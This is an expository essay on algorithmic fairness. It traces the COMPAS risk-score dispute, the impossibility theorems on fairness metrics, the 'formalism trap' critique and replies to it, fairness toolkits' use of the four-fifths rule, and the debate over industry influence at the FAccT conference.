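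Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as higher-risk. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores widened the disparity to about three to one. It also cited likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders receive a higher-risk rating. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica presented this comparison as independent of base rates. But if two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, their likelihood ratios must differ, so ProPublica was restating the original disagreement.

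*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found a more serious error. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders when preparing the two-year data. This inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values, but it does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

Both sides' figures could be right because the two sides divided the same count by different totals. The table counts 805 Black defendants who were rated higher-risk but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the same two calculations give 23% and 41%. By ProPublica's measure, COMPAS was much harder on Black defendants, and by Northpointe's it was slightly harder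 on white defendants.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement followed from a single equation:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, each for one group. To derive the equation, take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1−FNR)(1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives FPR, and N cancels out.

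Suppose two groups of 1,200 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in both.

- In the first group 600 people reoffend, and the tool flags 390 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 650 people in all, 260 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 260 out of 600, or about 0.43.
- In the second group 360 people reoffend, and the tool flags 234 of them. It flags 390 people in all, 156 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 156 out of 840, or about 0.19.

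The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong ones are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

A court could equalize false positive rates and keep the PPV at 0.6, but cutting the first group's rate to 0.19 would mean missing about 72% of its reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova calculated that the equivalent change in the Broward data would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The alternative is to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes Chouldechova's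 version of COMPAS that was wrong equally often about both groups. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues objected to such changes because a white defendant would get a higher rating than an equally risky Black defendant.

The equation also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates came from base rates. In ProPublica's counts, the rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher share of Black reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged, and 0.85 from the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap. Unequal base rates made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or how it was divided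 between false positives and false negatives.

### The exact results and their exceptions

Chouldechova's theorem concerns a yes-or-no rating. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. All three measures can match if the base rates are equal. They can also match if PPV is 1, meaning that the tool never flags anyone wrongly, although it may still miss reoffenders. The theorem does not apply to a tool that catches no reoffenders.

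Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the people with score v reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
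- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score is px + (1−p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p, so y = p(1 − x + y). If the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if y is 0 and x is 1. Every reoffender then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

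When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. The simplest way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds, so allowing small errors does not remove the conflict. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

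In the COMPAS data, however, p is the rate of rearrest. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people counted as non-reoffenders had probably committed another offence. Unequal policing may also explain part of the gap in base rates. The theorems remain true, but the conflict they describe is between measures based on rearrest, and it could be different for measures based on actual crime.

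### What formalisation achieved

Kleinberg told ProPublica that his first reaction to the dispute had been "We thought, can we fix it?" The proof ruled out a fix of the kind he had in mind. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, someone has to decide which errors matter more and who should bear them, even with a better algorithm. Darlington had reached a similar conclusion about tests in 1971, but the new result concerned a tool that courts were using, and journalists reported it to the public.

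Chouldechova showed how the choice affects defendants. Suppose a court gives everyone with a low rating the minimum penalty and everyone with a high rating the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties then equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero or twelve months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders, a difference that could not have been found from Northpointe's figures alone.

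Outsiders could also measure the disparity without Northpointe's cooperation. The company refused to disclose its formula, but an oblivious metric can be calculated from scores, groups and outcomes alone, so its main weakness was an advantage here. Narayanan (2025), who once worked in the field and now criticises it, still credits it with real influence in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. He argues that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and that algorithmic bias went from a fringe idea to near consensus within a few years.

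The researchers who did this mathematics also asked broader questions. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested that courts might end money bail altogether and use measures such as electronic monitoring. This counts against the idea that formal work necessarily crowds out the original concern. But there is little sign that the research helped the defendants in the data. Broward County officials told ProPublica that neither its reporting nor the research had led them to change how they used COMPAS.

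### From a workshop to a conference

The COMPAS dispute offered nearly everything a machine-learning paper needs. ProPublica had released its data, each competing definition of fairness fitted on one line, and the conflict between them could be proved mathematically. Within about five months of the original article, four groups working independently had concluded that no score could satisfy both sides. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) then used the Broward data to show that meeting common fairness definitions could greatly reduce public safety. By 2019, Barenstein reported, a growing number of studies were using ProPublica's data to test definitions of fairness. Researchers could also compete on results, and Feldman and colleagues had already reported that their repair method was more accurate than earlier ones at any chosen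 level of fairness. A team could do all this work without visiting a court or waiting for a policy to change.

Tractability also influenced the definitions. Hardt and colleagues noted that suitable versions of the distances Dwork and colleagues had proposed can be hard to find, and offered equalized odds as a way around the difficulty. They also said they wanted to avoid "subjective interpretation" of the features a model uses. These were sensible choices for a method that others could apply immediately. But Dwork and colleagues had wanted the public to debate who counts as similar, and equalized odds replaced that debate with a column of recorded outcomes. In critics' account of absorption, adopting a measurable stand-in like this is the second step.

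It is less clear that academic rewards caused the wider focus on disparities. Narayanan agrees that fairness attracted computer scientists because it gave them a clean technical problem, but he says it attracted other groups for different reasons. Lawyers could apply established discrimination law, journalists could count on readers to see a racial gap as wrong, and civil-rights groups gained new attention for old inequalities. His account is a participant's recollection, unsupported by counts. If he is right, having a clean technical problem helps explain what conferences published, but not why newspapers and campaigners concentrated on the same disparities. Weinberg argues that the COMPAS debates helped entrench statistical definitions of fairness in later research.

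In December 2014, before COMPAS made the new field famous, researchers held a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning at NIPS, the conference now named NeurIPS. The workshop became annual, and in February 2018 a separate conference on the same themes opened in New York. Its organisers dropped "machine learning" from the name and invited lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted the conference, which is now called FAccT. When Weinberg later surveyed critiques of fairness metrics, she chose FAccT as the main conference to search because of its range of disciplines.

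## The formalism trap and the replies to it, 2018–2022

The best-known critique of fairness metrics came from inside the field. Selbst and colleagues presented it in January 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2014 paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact. Selbst and colleagues used that definition as an example of what goes wrong. They called most individual contributions to the field "excellent on their own terms" but criticized its general method.

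That method depends on abstraction, which means treating a program as a box with defined inputs and outputs so that engineers can ignore whatever surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as a criminal court, of which a risk score is only one part. They borrowed the term "sociotechnical system" for a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine its effects. Researchers who certify the score alone can go wrong in five ways, which they call the framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps. Better mathematics could avoid some of these errors but not others, so each trap has to be examined separately to judge how far the critique reaches.

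### A guarantee that fails in court

The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A developer may promise that a court using a tool with certain cut-offs will keep the racial gap in treatment below some percentage. But judges make the decisions, and they may follow the tool, ignore it or depart from it in biased ways.

In an invented example, a tool comes with a guarantee that detention rates for Black and white defendants will differ by at most 2 percentage points. A court then handles 1,000 defendants from each group.

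| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 200 | 220 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 80 | 22 |
| Tool recommends release | 800 | 780 |
| Judge detains them anyway | 40 | 78 |
| Detained in the end | 160 (16%) | 276 (27.6%) |

The tool's recommended detention rates for white and Black defendants differ by 2 points, as promised, but the actual rates differ by 11.6 points. Checking how often the judge follows the tool would not expose the problem, because the judge agrees with it in 88% of white defendants' cases and 90% of Black defendants' cases. When the judge departs from the tool, the decision is usually more lenient for white defendants and harsher for Black defendants.

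The guarantee can also fail under a judge who ignores race. Suppose the developer calculated the gap assuming that courts would detain only people rated high-risk, but this judge also detains everyone rated medium-risk. If the medium band contains 150 white and 250 Black defendants, the judge detains 350 white and 470 Black defendants in total, a gap of 12 percentage points.

This is a strong objection to certifying a tool in isolation, because a developer can't honestly issue the guarantee before anyone knows how judges will use the tool. It doesn't rule out measurement, since the table is itself a formal analysis, and any court that recorded its judges' decisions could produce one. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend a model that includes at least one human or institutional element alongside the software.

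Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, found the framing trap in papers that treat fairness and accuracy as competing goals. Accuracy in these papers usually means agreement with past records. If lenders once marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that rightly approves such applicants will seem to sacrifice accuracy for fairness. Some of these trade-offs therefore come from bad data. Others are real, as when two groups repay loans at different rates and a lender has to approve equal shares of each. Cooper and Abrams also noted that researchers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but rarely the cost of accuracy.

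### Portability, ripple effects and solutionism

Programmers value code that they can reuse anywhere, and several fairness papers offered a module that would work with any predictive model, whether for bail or hiring. The portability trap is the assumption that fairness is reusable too. One method may assume that the data describe people accurately, while another assumes that the groups are really alike, so any gap in the data is a distortion. These assumptions call for opposite responses to the same gap, and the reasonable one can differ even between two courts. Selbst and colleagues compare such methods to the French generators and light bulbs that the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied in West Africa. The equipment failed there because its engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity.

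This trap is closely tied to what academia rewards. A method designed for one county's courts helps that county, but it is less likely to count as a contribution to machine learning than a module that works with any model. Selbst and colleagues warn that their field may put academics who need to publish new algorithms ahead of the people those algorithms affect. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, adds that computer science departments discourage qualitative research and work that puts social impact before new methods. These are insiders' impressions and aren't based on counts, but they fit Birhane and colleagues' finding that few highly cited papers justified their project by a social need.

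The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion. At sentencing, a score that predicts reoffending may lead courts to give more weight to confining dangerous people and less to rehabilitation, which has no score. Defendants can adapt too. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that included questions such as how many of a person's friends had been arrested, which gave defendants a reason to lie. A county might adopt a tool to release more people and then, after an election, use it to hold more. Nobody can learn these effects from data collected before the tool arrived, although a pilot study could reveal some.

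Solutionism is the failure to consider that the best response may involve no technology. A team that starts with a risk score can keep improving it without comparing it to a simpler policy, such as releasing everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default. Even if the score passed every fairness test, that would not show which policy is better.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that computer scientists can sometimes make the case against a technology themselves. When the US immigration agency ICE planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society, a group of experts told the agency that no computational method could do this reliably, and ICE later dropped the plan. But objecting that a tool doesn't work may encourage its owner to improve it. Nabil Hassein, an early critic of facial recognition,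 observed that making the technology equally accurate for all races is a very different project from restricting police use of it. A perfectly accurate system might be worse than an inaccurate one for people who object to the surveillance itself.

### Can any formula capture fairness?

The formalism trap is the most fundamental because it concerns the definitions of fairness themselves. Selbst and colleagues begin with the conflict between definitions that the impossibility results had exposed. Mathematics cannot determine which definition to prefer, so the choice has to come from the social context. When an employer screens résumés, wrongly rejecting an applicant ends that person's chances, while wrongly passing one only adds an interview. In a bail decision, the worst error may be a false alarm that keeps someone in jail.

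This argument applies to every formal definition, but it is only a limited objection to using one. Chouldechova and Kleinberg had drawn much the same conclusion from their own theorems. Verbal principles have the same weakness, since "treat like cases alike" doesn't specify which cases are alike. The argument shows that people have to choose a definition by the values it reflects, but they can still use the one they choose.

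Selbst and colleagues also suspect that fairness may have no valid mathematical definition, because it is procedural, contextual and contestable. Each of these properties raises a separate problem for a formula.

Fairness can depend on the procedure behind a decision. In US law, firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The person is fired either way, so an "oblivious" metric, which uses only decisions, groups and outcomes, cannot distinguish the two cases.

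However, a formal test can examine more than outcomes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the biases cancel out and selection rates look equal. Ferrara's method splits each prediction into the contributions of individual features, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. This test formally measures part of the decision process, so procedurality does not rule out every formal definition. But a legal procedure also gives people rights, such as the right to hear reasons and challenge them, and no property of a model can provide those. For risk scores, Selbst and colleagues suggest combining a model that lawyers can understand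 with a formal opportunity to dispute its result before the judge.

**Contextuality.** The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people draw distinctions all the time and that only cultural context determines which are wrong. The formula for demographic parity is the same whether the groups are defined by race or by handedness. Nothing in it explains why a racial gap in hiring needs justification much more urgently than a gap between left- and right-handed applicants.

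Context can still guide the choice of formula. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who criticise fairness constraints elsewhere, recommend comparing error rates in speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. There is no reason to expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap is good evidence of a faulty product. In medical screening, groups may differ in risk, so unequal error rates are much harder to interpret.

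*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) works out what someone has to believe for a particular fairness metric to be right. Demographic parity is defensible if the groups have equal innate potential, unjust circumstances caused the gap in their present abilities, and a positive decision benefits whoever receives it. Job interviews for qualified applicants may meet these conditions, but a preventive treatment with severe side effects does not, because it helps only people who would otherwise fall ill. If one group has more of a disease because its neighbourhoods lack affordable, nutritious food, demographic parity would require doctors to treat fewer of that group's patients, adding to the original injustice. Equalized odds is easier to defend when the groups have equal rates of disease but the model is less accurate for one of them. The paper confirms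 that fairness depends on context and shows how formal methods can take account of it, provided that someone does the moral reasoning first.

**Contestability.** Court cases, elections and campaigns change what a society considers discrimination. Selbst and colleagues argue that writing one definition into code takes sides in these disputes, and that doing so without a transparent process is undemocratic.

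Abebe and colleagues reply that an explicit definition can be easier to contest than a vague one. A rule that social workers must act in the "best interests of the child" lets them consider unusual facts, but it also leaves them important choices, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. The designer of a model has to specify what it predicts and what counts as high risk, and opponents can challenge both choices. Some pretrial tools, for example, predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing for any reason, although the legal question is whether the defendant will flee. Many people miss a hearing because they have no transport or are confused about the date. Because the designer had to state the prediction target, critics can show that it overstates the risk of flight.

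Writing down a goal can also expose an unnoticed disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city can subsidise one of two families. Without help, the first has a 60% chance of losing its home and the second a 20% chance. The subsidy would cut the first family's risk to 50% or the second's to 5%. The city should help the second family if it wants to minimise the expected number of lost homes (0.65, compared with 0.70 if it helps the first), but the first family if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues report that two defensible objectives of this kind can rank households for aid in exactly opposite orders.

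These benefits depend on access to the formula. Northpointe kept its formula secret, which made it as hard to contest as a judge's unspoken reasons. Abebe and colleagues also acknowledge that designers often choose a definition because the data for it are easy to get.

Selbst and colleagues also worry that a formula may end the argument prematurely. Sociologists of technology use the word "closure" for the point at which people stop disputing what a technology should do. People can reach closure by redefining the problem so that an available solution counts as solving it. Developers might come to assume that a system is fair because it has a fairness formula built in. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. This danger is plausible, but in the actual dispute over pretrial scores, more than a hundred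 civil-rights organisations opposed the existing tools or raised serious concerns about them while researchers were publishing definitions. If closure occurred, it was among developers or within the research literature, and the public argument continued.

### When a measure becomes a constraint

A metric can serve as a diagnostic that reveals a problem or as a constraint that a developer forces a model to satisfy. Abebe and colleagues mainly defend the diagnostic use. Their examples include Latanya Sweeney's discovery that online searches for first names associated with Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrests. But they warn that diagnostics tend to become targets, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They cite employers who enforce the four-fifths rule strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination.

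Weerts and colleagues examine what happens when a developer enforces equalized odds with Hardt and colleagues' separate, partly random cut-offs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model detects a disease in 90% of sick people in Group A but only 70% in Group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. Changing the cut-offs cannot make the model better at detecting the disease in Group B, so the hospital can equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for Group A. It could follow the model for three-quarters of Group A's patients and treat a random one in ten of the rest. The false positive rate in Group A would stay at 10%, but detection would fall to 70%, leaving 20 more of every 100 sick patients in that group untreated without helping anyone in Group B.

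Philosophers call this "levelling down", a term also used in the subtitle of *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). The objection is weaker when places are limited, because rejecting a candidate from one group leaves a place for someone from the other.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) also criticised formal fairness constraints, on statistical grounds. A risk score that ignores gender exaggerates the danger that women pose, because women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for men and women. Calibration, the standard that COMPAS did well on, is also a weak protection. In a neighbourhood where half the loan applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk, a bank that ignores incomes and credit histories can give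 everyone a score of 20%. If Black and white applicants there default at the same rate, the score is calibrated, and the bank can use it to reject every applicant, including those with a 5% risk. If most of the applicants are Black, this is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. They agree with Selbst and colleagues that satisfying a popular metric doesn't make a decision fair, but their remedy is better prediction, and they accept that error rates will usually differ between groups as a result. A court that followed their advice perfectly could still fall into the solutionism trap.

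Most of this evidence comes from calculating what a constraint would do, sometimes using real data. The closest thing to evidence from practice is about removing race from a model's inputs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that common diabetes calculators leave out race and so underestimate the risk for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that a fairness constraint is automatically safe, but it doesn't establish how often constraints have hurt people.

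### From formal to substantive fairness

Green objects to studying decisions in isolation, however well researchers choose the metric. Political philosophers distinguish formal equality, which means applying the same rules to everyone, from substantive equality, which also addresses how social hierarchies affect people's positions before a decision and the consequences for those who lose out. Green argues that algorithmic fairness has mostly pursued formal equality.

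A risk tool that never made a mistake would, on ProPublica's somewhat inflated figures, flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Because it made no errors, it would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Yet a court that jailed everyone flagged would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, because of differences in risk that Green attributes to past and present discrimination. Some metrics, such as demographic parity, would detect this 12-point gap. But the court could achieve parity by jailing more white defendants, which would not help the Black defendants in jail.

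Green instead proposes changing what happens before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce the differences in risk. Courts could also detain people for fewer offences and respond to high risk with practical support, so that a high score does less harm. Algorithms have a supporting role. Several US states, for example, use them to clear old criminal records faster. Green still considers formal methods appropriate when a disparity does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not make one worse.

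The impossibility theorems remain true, although the title of Green's paper promises an escape from them. They would matter less if groups had similar base rates or if a high-risk rating no longer led to jail. Social reform is slow, and a judge with a case tomorrow still needs some way to decide it. Detention policy can change faster, and Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and did not observe more reoffending. The claim that fairness researchers exclude structural reform from the start fits many of their models, in which a court can only release or detain, but it is less fair to the researchers themselves, some of whom suggested in 2016 that money bail should end.

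Formal methods can also help with the kind of reform that Green wants. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that offers defendants free rides to court so that fewer are arrested for missing a hearing. The city has 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, and a budget of $10,000. Rides for Black residents cost more on average because they live farther from the courthouse. The policy that maximises attendance gets 730 additional people to court but gives Black residents only about 30% of the rides. Splitting the rides equally gets 710 additional people there. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the policy that minimised total incarceration, and the most common choice was to divide the rides in proportion to each group's share of the population. People still have to decide which policy is fair, but the calculation lets them do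 so knowing that an equal split would get 20 fewer people to court.

### The critique in 2026

Researchers now routinely repeat the critique but still use the metrics. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) reports that formal criteria such as demographic parity still dominate the field, and describes them as precise, auditable and essential for regulatory compliance but insufficient on their own. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) accepts that statistical optimisation cannot address structural injustice, but still uses standard metrics to evaluate adjustments to early warning systems that outside vendors control. Academic rewards may explain why the metrics persist, but so may the needs of regulators, who have to check whether a company has complied and can do so much more easily with a ratio than with a requirement to understand the social context.

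The idea of the framing trap has gained support from safety engineering. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that accidents can happen even when every component of a system works as intended. They regard good results on fairness benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, because the benchmarks test only one component. They extend this argument to AI safety. They also return to the health-care model that used cost as a proxy for need, whose developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of proxy concealed it.

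Technical researchers have meanwhile used some of the objections to develop better methods. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) had warned that statistical definitions protect only the "average" member of a group. Auditors can look at smaller groups, such as older Black women, but small samples can produce large gaps by chance, a problem already noted in the 1978 hiring guidelines. Ferrara's tests adapt to the size of the group and identify cases with too little data to support a verdict.

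Ferrara also studies fairness in networks and rankings, in response to the complaint that metrics treat people as isolated individuals. For instance, a navigation app that minimises traffic may divert customers away from shops in some neighbourhoods. Ferrara calls this approach "structural", but uses the word more narrowly than Green does. Green's structural reforms change how much power a decision has over someone's life, while Ferrara's structures are links and comparisons between people or places that researchers can represent as data. Researchers could complete Ferrara's programme without discussing whether a court should jail people on the basis of a forecast.

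## Companies and conferences take up fairness, 2018–2023

While researchers argued over whether a formula could capture fairness, technology companies built such formulas into free software. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are toolkits, packages of code that engineers can add to their own projects. An engineer supplies a model's decisions and a column recording each person's group, and the toolkit calculates demographic parity, equalized odds and other metrics. Many toolkits also include methods for adjusting a model that scores badly. Large technology companies also set up responsible-AI teams, sponsored conferences and employed some of the conference organizers. Fairness researchers gained tools, money and jobs, but came to depend on companies whose products they studied.

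### How a guideline became a default

By February 2022, Fairlearn had been downloaded about 392,000 times and AI Fairness 360 about 179,000 times, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. Those counts overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Six of the seven toolkits in the paper's survey suggested a threshold of 80%, which comes from the four-fifths rule for hiring.

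The paper reconstructs the edits that turned the 1978 text into Feldman and colleagues' definition. The agencies had written that they would "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but Feldman and colleagues made the ratio the definition of disparate impact. They also replaced hiring with any favourable outcome, and race, sex and ethnicity with any characteristic with two values. Their definition compared each group with the majority, whereas the agencies had used the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer hires 50% of majority applicants, 70% of applicants from one minority and 45% from another. The second minority's ratio is 0.64 under the agencies' rule, which fails, and 0.9 under the new definition, which passes.

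The ratio also depends on which outcome the engineer treats as favourable. A bank that approves 95% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.95 and passes easily. But it refuses 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be refused.

A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 advised users to aim for a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 in an example about medical spending, where the hiring guidelines do not apply. Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the same range to other metrics, including false positive rates. By that standard, false positive rates of 40% and 49% pass despite a gap of 9 percentage points, while rates of 1% and 1.3% fail over a gap of 0.3 points.

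Fairlearn's developers suggested no threshold and warned users about the portability trap, so the critique by Selbst and colleagues had reached at least one widely used product. But one data scientist looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 instead. People who have to approve a model want a pass mark, and *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a law-review article, reports that practitioners often cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance. The survey of toolkits shows that engineers received the 80% figure without most of the legal procedure around it. The survey covers only what the toolkits' makers wrote, so it can't establish how many employers or banks relied on a passing ratio.

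### What the field published

Researchers at FAccT knew about such problems, and several studied their own field. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers and extended abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic of 69% of them and accountability of 26%. Most of the fairness papers concerned differences in outcomes between groups, and few dealt with fair procedure. Work on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation. Laufer and colleagues concluded that the heavy focus on machine learning and quantitative fairness was displacing discussion of AI policy and governance. However, accountability became a more common topic every year, and papers on law, social science and ethics also became more common.

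Many researchers tested their methods on the same few datasets. Among 75 papers that used ready-made data, 14 used Adult Income, 13 used COMPAS and eight used German Credit. Adult Income consists of US census records, and the usual task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which is not a decision that institutions make about people. A shared dataset lets researchers compare methods, but they learn little from it about a particular court or bank. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warned in 2021 that the problem gets worse when researchers take such data out of context and imply that their results have consequences for real systems. Only 23 of the 224 FAccT papers used original empirical data. Still, only about 6% of the papers used COMPAS as a dataset, so the conference depended on it less than the dataset's fame might suggest.

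Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, asked how often researchers dealt with actual harms. They rated 526 papers from FAccT and from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They called a paper "concrete" if it was grounded in an existing application or in particular groups of people, and "abstract" if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or a mainly mathematical treatment. The concrete share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021, while the share of papers that mentioned no effects on people fell from 61% to 29%.

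Nearly all of this improvement came from AIES, where the concrete share rose from 38% to 64%. At FAccT it was 56% in 2018, when the conference was tiny, and 54% in 2021. The figures begin after the formulas became popular, so they can't show whether researchers had paid more attention to concrete harms before then.

Two people independently rated most of the papers and agreed almost perfectly. As with the judges in the agent benchmark, this is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but not that they are valid. The coding scheme counts a primarily mathematical paper as abstract by definition, and some of the ratings depend on the raters' politics. The raters judged one project "inadequate" although it aimed to prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again, which is close to the practical support that Green recommends. They objected that the researchers had barely considered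 how the predictions would look to the people concerned, or the racial system behind the arrests.

Birhane and colleagues' reading of the COMPAS papers is more persuasive than their totals. They found that many authors used the data to demonstrate a fairer way of predicting reoffending without asking who gets arrested, or whether better prediction would help defendants. One paper used COMPAS to illustrate a new statistical test of fairness and contained little discussion of the justice system that produced the data. Exceptions included a quantitative study of racial bias in the arrest records themselves. Researchers could therefore use quantitative methods to examine arrests as a proxy for reoffending, but most of these papers accepted the proxy and improved the prediction.

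Members of the conference seem to have recognised the gap between what earned academic credit and what was useful. Laufer and colleagues asked them to rate five research topics. Algorithm development scored well for intellectual merit but trailed three other topics on benefit to society and priority for future work. This fits the critics' account of academic incentives, although only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and none described their politics as conservative or libertarian.

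### The Pymetrics audit

Several respondents also worried about the influence of industry. The most detailed case concerns Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants. Applicants completed short tasks resembling IQ-test questions, and a model scored them on their similarity to employees the client considered successful. In 2021 FAccT published an audit led by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, whose team had access to the source code and found that the software met the four-fifths standard.

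Pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its criteria, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, called this a key example of conflicted research. They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the tool had failed. They also pointed out that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when FAccT accepted it, and that Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

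Wilson and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Companies rarely let outsiders read their code, and the audit needed Pymetrics's cooperation to get access. They disclosed the funding, the limits on scope and the company's role, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Reviewers accepted the paper without knowing who wrote it, though this means they may not have known who paid for the audit either. Young and colleagues concede that a different arrangement might have produced the same result. The company post they cite for the advertising dates from May 2020, before the paper appeared, so it is weak evidence that Pymetrics was using the conference's approval to promote itself.

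The choice of question is harder to defend. Pymetrics adjusted its models to meet the four-fifths standard, so the audit largely checked for a property the company had built in. That check is useful because a company's claims about its own software may be false. But a passing ratio can't show that people who resemble current staff will do the job well, and the Supreme Court had demanded that kind of evidence from Duke Power in 1971. The audit comes close to capture, at least of one paper, because a company with a stake in the result helped choose the measure, paid for the test and used the result in its marketing.

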